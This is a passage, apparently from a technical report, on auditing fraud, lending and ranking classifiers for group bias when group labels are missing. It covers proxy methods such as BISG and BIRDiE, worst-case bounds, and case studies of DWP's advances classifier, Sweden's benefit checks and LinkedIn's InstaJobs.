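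Kallus and colleagues' main proofs concern overall decision rates and the true positive rate, P(D=1 | Y=1, G=g), which is the share of people in group g with the outcome whom the classifier flagged. The outcome test uses the hit rate, P(Y=1 | D=1, G=g). Swapping D and Y turns the true positive rate into the hit rate, and the mathematics doesn't depend on which variable is the decision. The result therefore also covers the gap in hit rates between groups, which they call "positive predictive value disparity".

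To calculate the possible gaps, they use the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits, which bound the overlap between two shares. If a share p of a cell belongs to a group and a share q of the cell are hits, the share that is both is

at least max(0, p + q − 1) and at most min(p, q).

The overlap can't be larger than either share, and if the shares add up to more than 100%, the overlap must be at least the excess. The same reasoning gave the worst-case bounds when the auditor knew the group shares of all the unrecorded people. Here the limits apply separately to each combination of name and address.

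If a cell of 100 flagged people has a 20% hit rate and 80 of them belong to group B, those 80 could account for anywhere from none to all 20 of the hits, so B's hit rate could be anywhere from 0 to 25%. If 95 belong to B, the other five can account for at most five hits, so B has between 15 and 20 hits and a hit rate between 15.8% and 21.1%.

In both cases, group A's hit rate in this cell could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. To bound the gap, the auditor also needs cells made up mostly of A. Suppose a second cell has 100 flagged people, 95 of them in A, and a 30% hit rate. Across the two cells, B has between 15 and 25 hits among its 100 members, and A has the remaining 25 to 35. A's hit rate is therefore between 0 and 20 points higher than B's. If each cell were split 80 to 20 instead, the gap could be anywhere from −30 to 50 points.

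Kallus and colleagues prove that combining the extremes of every cell gives sharp bounds when there are two groups. With more groups, the auditor needs a computer search to find which combinations of gaps can be true together. The auditor can narrow the bounds by assuming that the group mix changes only gradually between similar people, such as two people with the same decision and outcome whose incomes are $50,000 and $51,000. The auditor can't confirm that assumption from the two datasets, but can sometimes show that it is inconsistent with them.

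Census shares give much less information than the group shares among flagged people used in the cells above. Suppose 1,000 people have a certain combination of name and address, 950 of them belong to B, and the classifier flags 100 with a 20% hit rate. Up to 50 of the flagged people could belong to A. B's hit rate is 0% if those 50 include all the hits and 40% if they are all misses. If only 800 of the 1,000 people belong to B, every flagged person could belong to A, and B's hit rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

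### Mortgages and warfarin

Kallus and colleagues tested their method on two datasets that recorded race, so they could compare the bounds with the true gap. The first contained 14,903 US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, by white, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes up to $100,000. Kallus and colleagues hid the applicants' race and used county, income or both as proxies. When they compared each group's approval rate with everyone else's, the bounds always contained the true gap but were wide, and the 95% confidence intervals included zero. Sampling error was small, so a larger sample would hardly have narrowed the intervals.

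County predicted race better than income did, and adding income to county barely narrowed the range. With income as the only proxy, and assuming gradual change, white applicants' approval rate was either higher than Black applicants' or about the same, but the size of any gap was very uncertain. The data had no surnames or default records, so the study didn't test BISG or hit rates directly.

The second dataset covered 4,891 white, Black and Asian patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between people. Kallus and colleagues built an algorithm that recommended a high dose when it predicted that a patient needed more than 35 milligrams a week. They then compared, across races, how often it recommended a high dose to patients who actually needed one. They used half the patients as the dataset with outcomes and the other half as the dataset with race.

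The proxies were the patients' other medications and genetic variants that help predict both race and warfarin dose. With the genetic variants alone, the bounds showed that the algorithm detected the need for a high dose less often in Asian patients than in others. With medications added, the bounds also showed, at the 95% confidence level, that it detected this need more often in Black patients than in others. The comparison between white and Black patients remained inconclusive even with both proxies. Bounds can therefore be conclusive when proxies are strong, but few agencies have proxies as informative as genetic data.

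### Learning from the people whose group is recorded

An auditor with partly missing labels has a set of flagged people whose group and outcome are both known, which Kallus and colleagues' setting lacks. The auditor can use this set to estimate how likely someone with a given name, address and outcome is to belong to each group, then apply those probabilities to people without a label. Few flagged people share both a surname and an address, so the auditor needs a statistical model, such as one that adjusts the BISG probabilities according to whether the flag was right.

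This can correct both problems with BISG because the probabilities now describe flagged people instead of residents and differ between hits and misses. In the two-cell example, if hit rates depend only on race, Black people make up 8 of the 14 hits in the first cell (57%) and 72 of the 86 misses (84%). Using these percentages as weights instead of 80% for everyone gives the correct gap of 20 points.

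The method works if group labels are missing at random given name, address and outcome. This means that among flagged people who share all three, those with and without a label have the same mix of groups.

Selective recording can violate this condition. Suppose the classifier wrongly flagged 200 people with similar names and addresses, half of them Black and half white. If 40 of the Black people and 80 of the white people gave their race, a third of the recorded people are Black. An auditor who applied that share to the 80 unrecorded people would estimate that about 27 of them are Black, when 60 are. As with the earlier weighting by office, the auditor can't detect the mistake from the recorded answers alone.

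If people without race labels have a higher average BISG probability of being Black than people with labels, then whether race is recorded is related to race or to something associated with it. The auditor can adjust for the part of this difference that names and addresses reveal. But even if the averages match, Black and white people with the same name and address may still differ in their willingness to report their race.

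### Assuming that surnames don't affect the outcome

McCartan and colleagues' method gives a single estimate without any recorded labels. They assume that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded features. For party registration, this means white voters named Smith and white voters named Thomas in the same area are equally likely to be Democrats. Weighting instead requires white and Black voters named Smith in the same area to be equally likely to be Democrats, which is harder to believe.

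Under their assumption, each surname provides an equation. The hit rate for people with that surname is the average of the racial groups' hit rates, weighted by the surname's racial mix in that place. If the two cells in the example are in the same town and differ only in surname, the equations are

0.8b + 0.2w = 14% and 0.2b + 0.8w = 26%,

where b and w are the hit rates for Black and white people. The solution is b = 10% and w = 30%. A real dataset has far more surnames than racial groups, so there are more than enough equations, provided that the surnames differ sufficiently in their racial mix.

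Solving the equations directly can give impossible answers. For example, if the hit rates for the two surnames had been 5% and 35%, the solution for b would have been −5%. McCartan and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian model called BIRDiE, which keeps every rate between 0 and 100% and can share information between places.

For an outcome test, the assumption has to cover the flag as well as the outcome, because the test includes only flagged people. McCartan and colleagues show how to include a second variable such as the flag. For each race, an auditor could estimate the shares of people the classifier flagged correctly, flagged wrongly and didn't flag, then divide the correctly flagged share by the total flagged share. This starts from race probabilities for everyone the classifier scored, so the auditor doesn't need to know the racial mix of the flagged people in advance. But if the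 classifier scores only benefit claimants, census figures for all residents may be a poor starting point.

The assumption fails if somebody acts on the surname itself. For example, staff who check fraud flags might be more suspicious of people with foreign-sounding names, so the decision to decline a request would depend on the name as well as on race. The assumption can also fail because racial categories are broad. If people of Chinese and Indian descent have different outcomes, surnames will help predict the outcome among Asian people.

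McCartan and colleagues tested the method on the North Carolina voters, who had reported their own race. Black voters were 54.6 points more likely than white voters to be registered Democrats. The estimates, all based on the same BISG probabilities, were:

| Method | Estimated gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Probabilities as weights | 24.1 |
| Likeliest group | 32.5 |
| BIRDiE, each area estimated separately | 47.9 |
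| BIRDiE, areas sharing information | 48.5 |

They also estimated party registration separately for people who had and hadn't voted in 2020, which resembles estimating hit rates separately for people a classifier has and hasn't flagged. They measured accuracy by total variation distance, which is an upper limit on the error in any probability calculated from the estimates. The distance was about 0.05 for BIRDiE, 0.15 for assigning each person to their most likely group, and 0.20 for weighting.

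To check their assumption, McCartan and colleagues sorted most surnames into nine groups by origin. Surname origin was slightly correlated with party registration, even among voters of the same race in the same county. Voters with names common among families long established in the United States, such as Smith and Brown, leaned more Republican than the model predicted. But the correlations were mostly around 0.01, and allowing for surname origin changed the estimated registration rates by only 1 point on average and 3.6 points at most.

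These results make BIRDiE look much better than weighting, but they don't show that it would work as well in an outcome test. An error of 6 points matters little when the true gap is 55, but unless the error shrinks along with the gap, it could hide or reverse a typical hit-rate gap. An audit also has far fewer than a million flagged people. And McCartan and colleagues left out the 22% of voter records that lacked race or that they couldn't match to a file of precise addresses. An auditor would apply the method to people who hadn't given their race, and their names may be a less reliable guide to it.

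### Using lists of names instead of census tables

BISG requires a table showing the racial make-up of each surname. The US Census Bureau's table covers only surnames that appear at least 100 times and a few broad racial categories, and most countries have nothing similar. A method that Chasalow and colleagues released in October 2026 and revised in November replaces the table with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can write.

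Software first converts each name into numbers, giving similar names similar numbers, and scores how closely each name resembles the names listed for each group. It then clusters names with similar scores and estimates how common each cluster is in each group by comparing places with different racial mixes.

For example, suppose that names in a certain cluster belong to 5% of people in a town that is 10% Hispanic and 21% of people in a town that is 50% Hispanic. If the share of Hispanic people with such a name is the same in both towns, and so is the share of other people, then those shares must be 41% and 1%. Someone with such a name in the first town therefore has a 4.1/5, or 82%, chance of being Hispanic.

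This version of the method doesn't need accurate lists, because comparing places corrects for names on the wrong list. Poor lists only make the final probabilities less informative. The method does require each cluster to be equally common among members of a group wherever they live, but BISG has the stronger requirement that this hold for every surname. If two counties have Hispanic populations with different national origins, the weaker condition still holds as long as each cluster covers the same share of Hispanic surnames in both counties.

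Chasalow and colleagues tested the method on a million voters from each of Florida and North Carolina, using lists written by Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They combined the resulting probabilities with BIRDiE to estimate the Democratic share of each racial group in every county. For white voters, the typical error was within 0.1 points of that with standard BISG in both states. For Black voters, it was 0.4 points larger than with standard BISG in Florida and 1.0 points smaller in North Carolina.

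The results were weaker for Asian voters, with errors 0.7 points larger than standard BISG's in Florida and 1.6 points larger in North Carolina. The likely reason is that Gemini's list of Asian surnames was poor. Only 17% of the Florida voters with a surname on it were Asian, compared with 64% for a list that Chasalow and colleagues made from census data. Gemini's list included Lee, for example, but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black.

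Another version of the method works without data on where each group lives, but it needs lists of names that no one outside the group has, which are hard to make. In a test on the 1900 US census, only 19% of the people with a surname on the Chinese list were Chinese, even after Chasalow and colleagues removed names that also appeared on other groups' lists.

Name lists could make proxies available to agencies outside the United States and for smaller ethnic groups. The lists only replace the table that BISG starts from, so agencies would still need an assumption linking names, groups and outcomes.

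### How much proxy error a result can withstand

Instead of relying on one assumption, an auditor can ask how the result would change if the group probabilities were wrong by various amounts. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, derive a formula for this that covers hit rates as well as other measures of accuracy. The error in a group's weighted hit rate is

[(1 − h_w) × h × e₁ − h_w × (1 − h) × e₀] / P(G=g | D=1),

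where h is the hit rate for all flagged people and h_w is the group's weighted hit rate. The average errors in the group probabilities are e₁ among hits and e₀ among misses. If only race matters in the two-cell example, the probabilities put the Black share of hits at 41%, when it is really 25%, and the Black share of misses at 52%, when it is really 56%. With e₁ at 16 points and e₀ at −4, the formula gives the same error of 6.4 points as before.

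The auditor has to choose a plausible range for both errors. In one of Wastvedt and colleagues' simulations, a range of 3 points either way was enough even when group membership affected the outcome fairly strongly, but the group probabilities in that simulation were nearly perfect. In the two-cell example, the same range would put the Black hit rate between 14.6% and 18.2%, when the true rate is 10%.

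The formula also requires each group's share of the people flagged. When Wastvedt and colleagues study how often an algorithm misses a disease, they need each group's share of the people who have it, which they can estimate from published health data. No equivalent source exists for the people a particular classifier has flagged. Wastvedt and colleagues also derive a limit on the error that doesn't require a range for e₁ and e₀, but they find it too loose to be useful for hit rates.

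Their case study concerns an algorithm that identifies older women who should be tested for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. They rebuilt it using the records of women on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, and evaluated it on 100,000 of those women. They compared false positive and false negative rates, not hit rates, across racial groups, estimating membership with BISG and with a version that also uses first names. They then assumed that the average group probabilities were wrong by 5%, 10% or 20% of each group's true share.

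If errors in the estimated group probabilities were unrelated to the algorithm's mistakes, some differences in false positive rates between groups remained even when those errors were large. If the two kinds of error were perfectly correlated and the group probabilities were wrong by 20%, the ranges of false positive rates for all four groups overlapped, so the apparent differences might not have been real.

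Wastvedt and colleagues think the errors are probably unrelated in this case, because they see no reason why osteoporosis should be more or less common among people who have an unusual name for their racial group or who live where few others share their race. This argument is less convincing for loans or benefit fraud. A Black borrower in a mostly white neighbourhood may well have a different income from other Black borrowers, and BISG is especially likely to get that borrower's race wrong.

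The analysis is also less useful for small groups. Wastvedt and colleagues cite a measure of how well BISG distinguishes members of a group from everyone else, on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. BISG scores at least 0.93 for each of the four largest groups but only 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. An auditor would have to allow for errors that are large relative to a small group's share of the population, and the resulting range may be too wide to show whether the group's hit rate differs from those of other groups.

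## Audits of classifiers in use

Inferring group membership from names and addresses can at best recover the true hit-rate gap, which may still reflect how risk is spread within each group, a problem called infra-marginality. An auditor who has the classifier's scores and cut-off can test the thresholds more directly by comparing only people who scored just above the cut-off. This largely removes infra-marginality, but it leaves far fewer people to compare and doesn't address missing labels.

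### What access to scores changes

An auditor of a fraud classifier with a cut-off of 0.60 might look only at people who scored between 0.60 and 0.62. If fraud becomes 2 points more common over that range in each group, each group's hit rate is 0 to 2 points above its effective threshold, which is the fraud rate among members who scored exactly 0.60. Sampling error aside, a 10-point gap in hit rates then means a gap of 8 to 12 points in effective thresholds. Among everyone flagged, the average excess over the threshold could easily differ between groups by 10 points or more, so the same gap in hit rates would reveal little about the thresholds.

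A narrower band leaves less excess but contains fewer people. An auditor needs about 1,100 people from each group to have an 80% chance of telling a hit rate of 20% from one of 25%. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP said that its Universal Credit advances classifier had identified around 7,000 requests over three years that staff then rejected. That is about 2,300 hits a year across all scores and groups, so it could take many years to collect enough cases near the cut-off to study a small ethnic minority. An auditor can use more of the data by fitting a curve of hit rate against score for each group and comparing the curves at the cut-off, but the answer then depends partly on the shape of the curves.

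Sometimes no applicants are near the cut-off. Jung and colleagues describe a bank that approves everyone with at least a 90% chance of repayment. White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance, and Black applicants either a 99% or a 50% chance. An auditor with the scores would see that every approved applicant is well past the cut-off, so the gap in repayment rates needn't mean a double standard. But the auditor couldn't estimate the effective thresholds from outcomes at the cut-off, because there are no applicants there.

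Missing labels cause the same trouble in a narrow band as they do among everyone flagged. Suppose 1,000 people scored just above the cut-off:

| | Hits | People | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as group A | 60 | 300 | 20% |
| Recorded as group B | 110 | 500 | 22% |
| No group recorded | 40 | 200 | 20% |

The recorded gap, A's rate minus B's, is −2 points. The worst-case bounds on the true gap are −14.7 and +12.7 points, or about −19 and +17 after allowing for sampling error. The classifier might therefore apply a much lower threshold to group A, a much lower one to group B, or the same one to both. Because the recorded gap is so small, even 23 unrecorded people would be enough to put the sign of the true gap in doubt.

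The auditor can still use the scores to decide whose labels are worth pursuing. Contacting these 200 people again is much cheaper than contacting everyone the classifier flagged, and if they all answered, the uncertainty from missing labels would disappear.

### LinkedIn's job notifications

In *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021) made an early direct check of an outcome test against a deployed classifier's scores. The test is meant for auditors who can see only the order in which an algorithm ranks people. To validate it, they used LinkedIn's InstaJobs algorithm, which selected members to notify about a job. InstaJobs predicted whether a member would apply and whether a recruiter would pay attention to the application, combined the two predictions into one score, and notified everyone whose score was above a threshold.

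The test extends Becker's argument to rankings. An unbiased ranker puts the candidates with the best expected outcomes first. If Y_a is the outcome of the person in position a and Y_b that of someone lower down, then

E[Y_a − Y_b | groups of the people ranked] ≥ 0.

The person ranked higher should do at least as well on average, whichever group each belongs to. If women ranked first did worse on average than the men ranked second to them, swapping each such pair would improve the ranker's results. Suppose first place has a weight of 1 and second place a weight of 0.63, as in one common measure of ranking quality. If the woman's expected outcome is 10 and the man's is 12, the ranking is worth 10 + 0.63 × 12 = 17.6 before the swap and 12 + 0.63 × 10 = 18.3 after it. An auditor only needs to compare neighbours, because if each person does at least as well on average as the next, each also does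 at least as well as everyone ranked lower.

For each of about 193,000 jobs, Roth and colleagues ranked the 11 highest-scoring candidates, or fewer if LinkedIn had notified fewer, since outcomes were available only for notified candidates. They compared women with men ranked immediately below them. At all ten ranks the lower-ranked men had better outcomes on average, and the difference was statistically significant at eight. When a man was ranked immediately above a woman, the man did better at every rank, as an unbiased ranking requires.

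Roth and colleagues could then check the result against the scores. Men did better than women with the same score, which means the score understated men's prospects. A notification is a benefit, so men faced the higher effective threshold.

The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that the ranking test can find a real difference in calibration. But it comes from a single algorithm on which both methods found a difference, so it doesn't show how often the test would miss such a difference elsewhere. Both methods also used the same outcomes. If recruiters gave more attention to men's applications than to equally good ones from women, men would appear to do better than their scores predicted, and neither method would show why.

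Passing the test doesn't show that a ranker is unbiased, because neighbours in a ranking usually differ in quality, and this difference can hide a small bias. Suppose a ranker deducts 2 points from every man and, after that deduction, each person scores 3 points higher on average than the next. Women ranked just above men will still do 1 point better on average, so the ranker passes. Longer lists can reveal smaller biases because neighbours are closer in quality. If candidates' expected outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100, neighbours are about 10 points apart in a list of nine and 1 point apart in a list of 99. Roth and colleagues prove that whenever the inequalities hold, some unbiased ranker could have produced the data, so no test using only ranks, groups and outcomes could detect a bias that this one misses.

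Missing labels would remove a larger share of the data from this test than from an ordinary comparison of hit rates, because the test compares pairs of candidates and needs a label for both. Roth and colleagues don't report how many candidates had no recorded gender. If a random fifth of them had none, 36% of the pairs would be unusable. An auditor could remove those people from the lists and pair the candidates on either side of them, but these candidates would be further apart in quality, which makes small biases harder to find. LinkedIn has since retired the version of InstaJobs that Roth and colleagues studied.

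### DWP's advances classifier

DWP knew the outcome of every request that its advances classifier flagged, so it could have calculated worst-case bounds for race, sex and disability instead of leaving them out of its audit. For the groups that it did compare, it published ratios and not the rates themselves:

| Group | Compared with | Flag rate (ratio) | Hit rate (ratio) | Robust outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
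| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Inconclusive |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Inconclusive |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Lower threshold |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Lower threshold |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Lower threshold |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconclusive |
| Couples | Single people | 0.83 | 0.24 | Inconclusive |
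| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | Inconclusive |

The last column applies Gaebler and Goel's rule to DWP's figures. All the ratios are statistically distinguishable from 1 except the hit-rate ratio for non-UK nationals. Flags become more frequent and less accurate in each age group above 44. The oldest group is unusual because people over 65 can get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after moving from tax credits. They made up 0.1% of the data.

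The same ratio of hit rates can reflect a small or a large difference in how often flags are mistaken. DWP counts a ratio as "notable" only if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25, so the figure of 0.86 for claimants aged 45 to 54 doesn't qualify. If 20% of flags on the comparison group were right, that ratio would mean 17% were right for claimants aged 45 to 54, and the share of mistaken flags would rise only from 80% to 83%. If 90% were right for the comparison group, the ratio would mean 77% for those claimants, and the share of mistaken flags would more than double, from 10% to 23%.

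The ratios put a limit on how many requests the classifier flags, a figure that DWP withholds. No group can have a flag rate above 100%, so if the oldest claimants' rate was 49.24 times that of claimants aged 35 to 44, the younger group's rate was at most 2.03%. By the same reasoning, the limit is 5.7% for those aged 55 to 65 and lower for every other group under 66.

DWP warns that its results for nationality, couples and illness can't be used as approximations for any protected characteristic. Big Brother Watch objects in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that these characteristics also serve as proxies for ethnicity, marital status and disability. DWP's warning seems right about measurement, because many members of ethnic minorities in Britain are UK nationals, so nearly equal hit rates by nationality could hide a large gap by ethnicity. But the objection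 also has merit, since a classifier that treats non-UK nationals differently will probably affect some ethnic groups more than others.

The 2025 assessment disclosed more than an earlier one, in which redactions made it unclear which age groups the system was more likely to target wrongly, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Members of Parliament have had little success in getting more information. In October 2026 one MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what proportion staff had upheld and how both rates varied by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The advances classifier refers requests for payment to staff for a check,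 which may be why the reply didn't cover it.

### Sweden's benefit checks

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to select benefit applicants for investigation. According to Amnesty International, the agency refused to give journalists data on the system, but they obtained aggregate results of investigations into a sample of flagged cases, with the demographic characteristics of the people involved. They could get these results only because a government inspectorate had already requested the same data. The journalists used six fairness measures, including predictive parity, which compares hit rates.

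Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* found that the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women as men, although random checks showed that women made no more mistakes on their applications than men. This finding doesn't depend on hit rates. Missing labels probably had little effect on it, since Swedish personal identity numbers encode a person's sex.

Under the monotone likelihood ratio property, equal average risk for women and men and more frequent flagging of women would imply a lower threshold for women. If one group has more high-risk people, the property requires it to have a higher average risk too. Two groups with the same average risk must then have the same risk distribution, so a classifier can flag a larger share of one group only by applying a lower threshold to it. The hit rate for women would also be lower.

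The argument fails if the model can tell risky applications from safe ones better for women than for men. Suppose 10% of each group make mistakes. Among women, 15% have a 28% risk and the rest have about a 7% risk, while among men, 10% have a 28% risk and the rest have an 8% risk. A single threshold of 20% would select women 1.5 times as often as men, with a hit rate of 28% for both. Equal hit rates would support this explanation, while a lower hit rate for women would support the claim that they face a lower threshold. The argument also fails if the random checks count different kinds of mistake from those the model is meant to predict.

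Sweden's data protection authority began looking into the system in June 2025, and the agency has since suspended the model, as Computer Weekly reported.

### What random checks add

With most classifiers, auditors see outcomes only for the people flagged. They can calculate a hit rate from these outcomes, but they can't tell how common fraud is in each group or how many cases the classifier misses. Random checks of unflagged people provide the missing information. DWP's control cases, for example, mix a random sample of requests that the classifier rated low-risk with high-risk ones.

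DWP uses this sample to measure how well the classifier works, and found that flagged requests proved fraudulent 2.9 times as often as sampled ones. It says the sample combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant half of each, the ratio couldn't be above 2, because half the sample would have the same fraud rate as the flagged requests. DWP must therefore have sampled both kinds at the same rate or adjusted the results. Either way, the sample should represent all requests, and because the classifier flags so few of them, staff must have judged unflagged requests fraudulent about a third as often as flagged ones.

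DWP didn't break these results down by group. If it did, the public could see whether older claimants' requests are less often fraudulent in general or only when the classifier flags them. But even a large random sample may contain few fraudulent requests from a small group. If 2% of unflagged requests are fraudulent, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 fraudulent ones, with about two from a group that made up a tenth of the sample.

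An agency can learn more from the same number of checks by concentrating them just below the cut-off. The results should be close to those just above it, so combining the two roughly doubles the number of people available for estimating each group's effective threshold. Comparing them also tests the staff who do the checking. True risk should not jump at the cut-off, so if staff reject 30% of requests just above it and 15% just below, they probably know which requests the classifier flagged and treat them more harshly.

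The problem is harder for lenders because applicants they refuse have no repayment record. Coots and colleagues could compare returns only on loans that the lender they audited had made. A lender could observe some of the missing outcomes by approving a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off, but this would lead to more defaults.

Jung and colleagues propose that auditors predict each person's risk of the outcome from all the available information, including group membership, then compare decision rates among people with the same predicted risk. Jung and colleagues applied this method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people with the same estimated risk, and the disparities were substantially larger than those estimated by a standard regression that controls for every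 recorded detail.

This method would directly reveal unequal thresholds in a classifier. If the cut-off corresponds to a 60% risk for group A and 45% for group B, the classifier will flag people with a 50% risk only if they belong to B. But the auditor has to predict the risk of unflagged members of A. Without random checks, those predictions are based entirely on data about flagged people, who may differ from unflagged people in ways that the records don't show. The method also requires group labels for unflagged people, which the outcome test doesn't.

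### When staff can see a person's group

DWP's staff don't see the risk rating, but the information they review probably includes the claimant's name and age. Treating one group even slightly more harshly would raise its recorded hit rate. For example, if staff caught every fraud but wrongly rejected 5% of a group's honest requests, its recorded hit rate would rise from 20% to 24%.

If group membership influences staff decisions about which requests are fraudulent, access to the classifier's scores can't correct the hit rates. An agency could check for this by having other staff decide a random sample of the same requests again, with names and other signs of group membership removed. If the gap in hit rates between groups changed, the original decisions would be a poor measure of fraud.

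### Pooled cut-offs and retrained models

A file covering a year's decisions may combine several cut-offs. Suppose a classifier had a cut-off corresponding to a 20% risk of fraud in the first half of the year, and a new version had one corresponding to 40% in the second half. Each version applied the same effective threshold to both groups, but most of the people from group A who were close to the cut-off applied in the first half, and most of those from group B in the second:

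| | First version: hits | Second version: hits | Pooled hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 of 400 | 40 of 100 | 24% |
| Group B | 20 of 100 | 160 of 400 | 36% |

The groups did not differ under either version, but the pooled figures show a 12-point gap, which suggests that the classifier flagged group A on weaker grounds. Pooling can also hide a real double standard. If group B's hit rates had been 10% and 30%, with 150 people flagged by the first version and 350 by the second, its pooled rate would have been 24%, the same as A's, even though its threshold was 10 points lower under both versions.

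Missing group labels can create the same false gap when the groups are evenly spread across versions. Suppose each version flags 250 people from each group who are close to the cut-off, so both groups' pooled hit rates are 30%. If a new form leaves only a fifth of group A's members with a label under the second version, and everyone else has one, the auditor sees 70 hits among 300 labelled people in group A, or 23.3%. Within each version, labels are equally likely to be missing for hits and misses, so the hit rates for each version are correct and only the pooled figure is wrong.

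An auditor can fix both problems by comparing the groups separately for each version and cut-off, then averaging the gaps using the same weights for both groups. This is possible only if the log records which version and cut-off applied to each person. Some agencies may have a new cut-off every day, for instance if they flag the 50 highest scores because staff can check only 50 cases. In that case, the auditor should group days with similar cut-offs. Matching cases by their distance from the day's cut-off would bring back the problem in the table, because a case just above a low cut-off is less risky than one just above a high one.

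Retraining also makes audits go out of date. DWP retrains its classifier when performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities, and it said in July 2025 that it would do so because of the results for age and nationality. After retraining, the ratios for 2024–25 describe a model no longer in use. An inside auditor could run the new version on the old requests to see which it would have flagged, but would know the outcomes only for those that staff had checked. If the new version flags 1,000 old requests and staff had checked 600 of them, the 400 unknown outcomes leave a range of 40 percentage points for the overall hit rate, even if every group label were present.

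A model retrained only on cases that an earlier version flagged may also keep that version's mistakes. If the old scores were too low for one group, few of its members were flagged, so the new model has few examples showing that their risk is higher. Random checks supply such examples. According to Lighthouse Reports (2024), the Swedish agency would not confirm whether it had trained its algorithms on random samples.

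### Auditing by query

An auditor who can't get an agency's records may still be able to submit test cases to its classifier and see what comes back. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, developed a method for doing this with as few queries as possible. A regulator sets a tolerance, such as a 10-point difference between groups. The auditor takes cases one at a time from a prepared pool of people whose group is known, and after each answer compares how well the results fit a difference above the tolerance with how well they fit one within it:

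Λ = log(highest likelihood with a gap above the tolerance / highest likelihood with a gap within it).

The audit stops when Λ is high enough to indicate a violation or low enough to indicate compliance. For example, suppose the classifier has flagged 30% of one group and 15% of the other after 200 queries for each. The 15-point gap exceeds the tolerance, but Λ is only about 0.74, so the results are about twice as likely under the best-fitting violation as under the best-fitting compliant case. If the auditor requires a ratio of 19 to 1, a common standard, and the flag rates stay the same, the audit will need about 1,600 queries in all. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that audits often ended without an answer when the true gap was close to the tolerance. An auditor who sees scores as well as decisions could need far fewer queries, but not for every measure.

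The method tests for differences in decision rates or in true positive rates, neither of which measures a threshold. In the earlier example of two groups with a single 50% threshold, the classifier flagged 50% of group A and 20% of group B. It caught 87.5% of the true cases in A and 64% of those in B. With a 10-point tolerance, the classifier would fail both audits even though it applied the same threshold to both groups.

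An auditor who queries the classifier can avoid missing labels by filling the pool with people whose group is known. If their outcomes are known too, the auditor could calculate the hit rate among those the classifier flags. This would take many queries, because a classifier that flags 2% of people flags only one person per 50 queries on average. The hit rate in the pool may also differ from the one in use, since the people in the pool may have different risks from those who apply. Effective thresholds estimated from the pool are more likely to hold for real applicants. If the classifier returns scores, the auditor can compare outcomes between groups for people in the pool who scored just above the cut-off. The result will hold for real applicants as long as members of each group with a given score have the same risk in the pool as among applicants.
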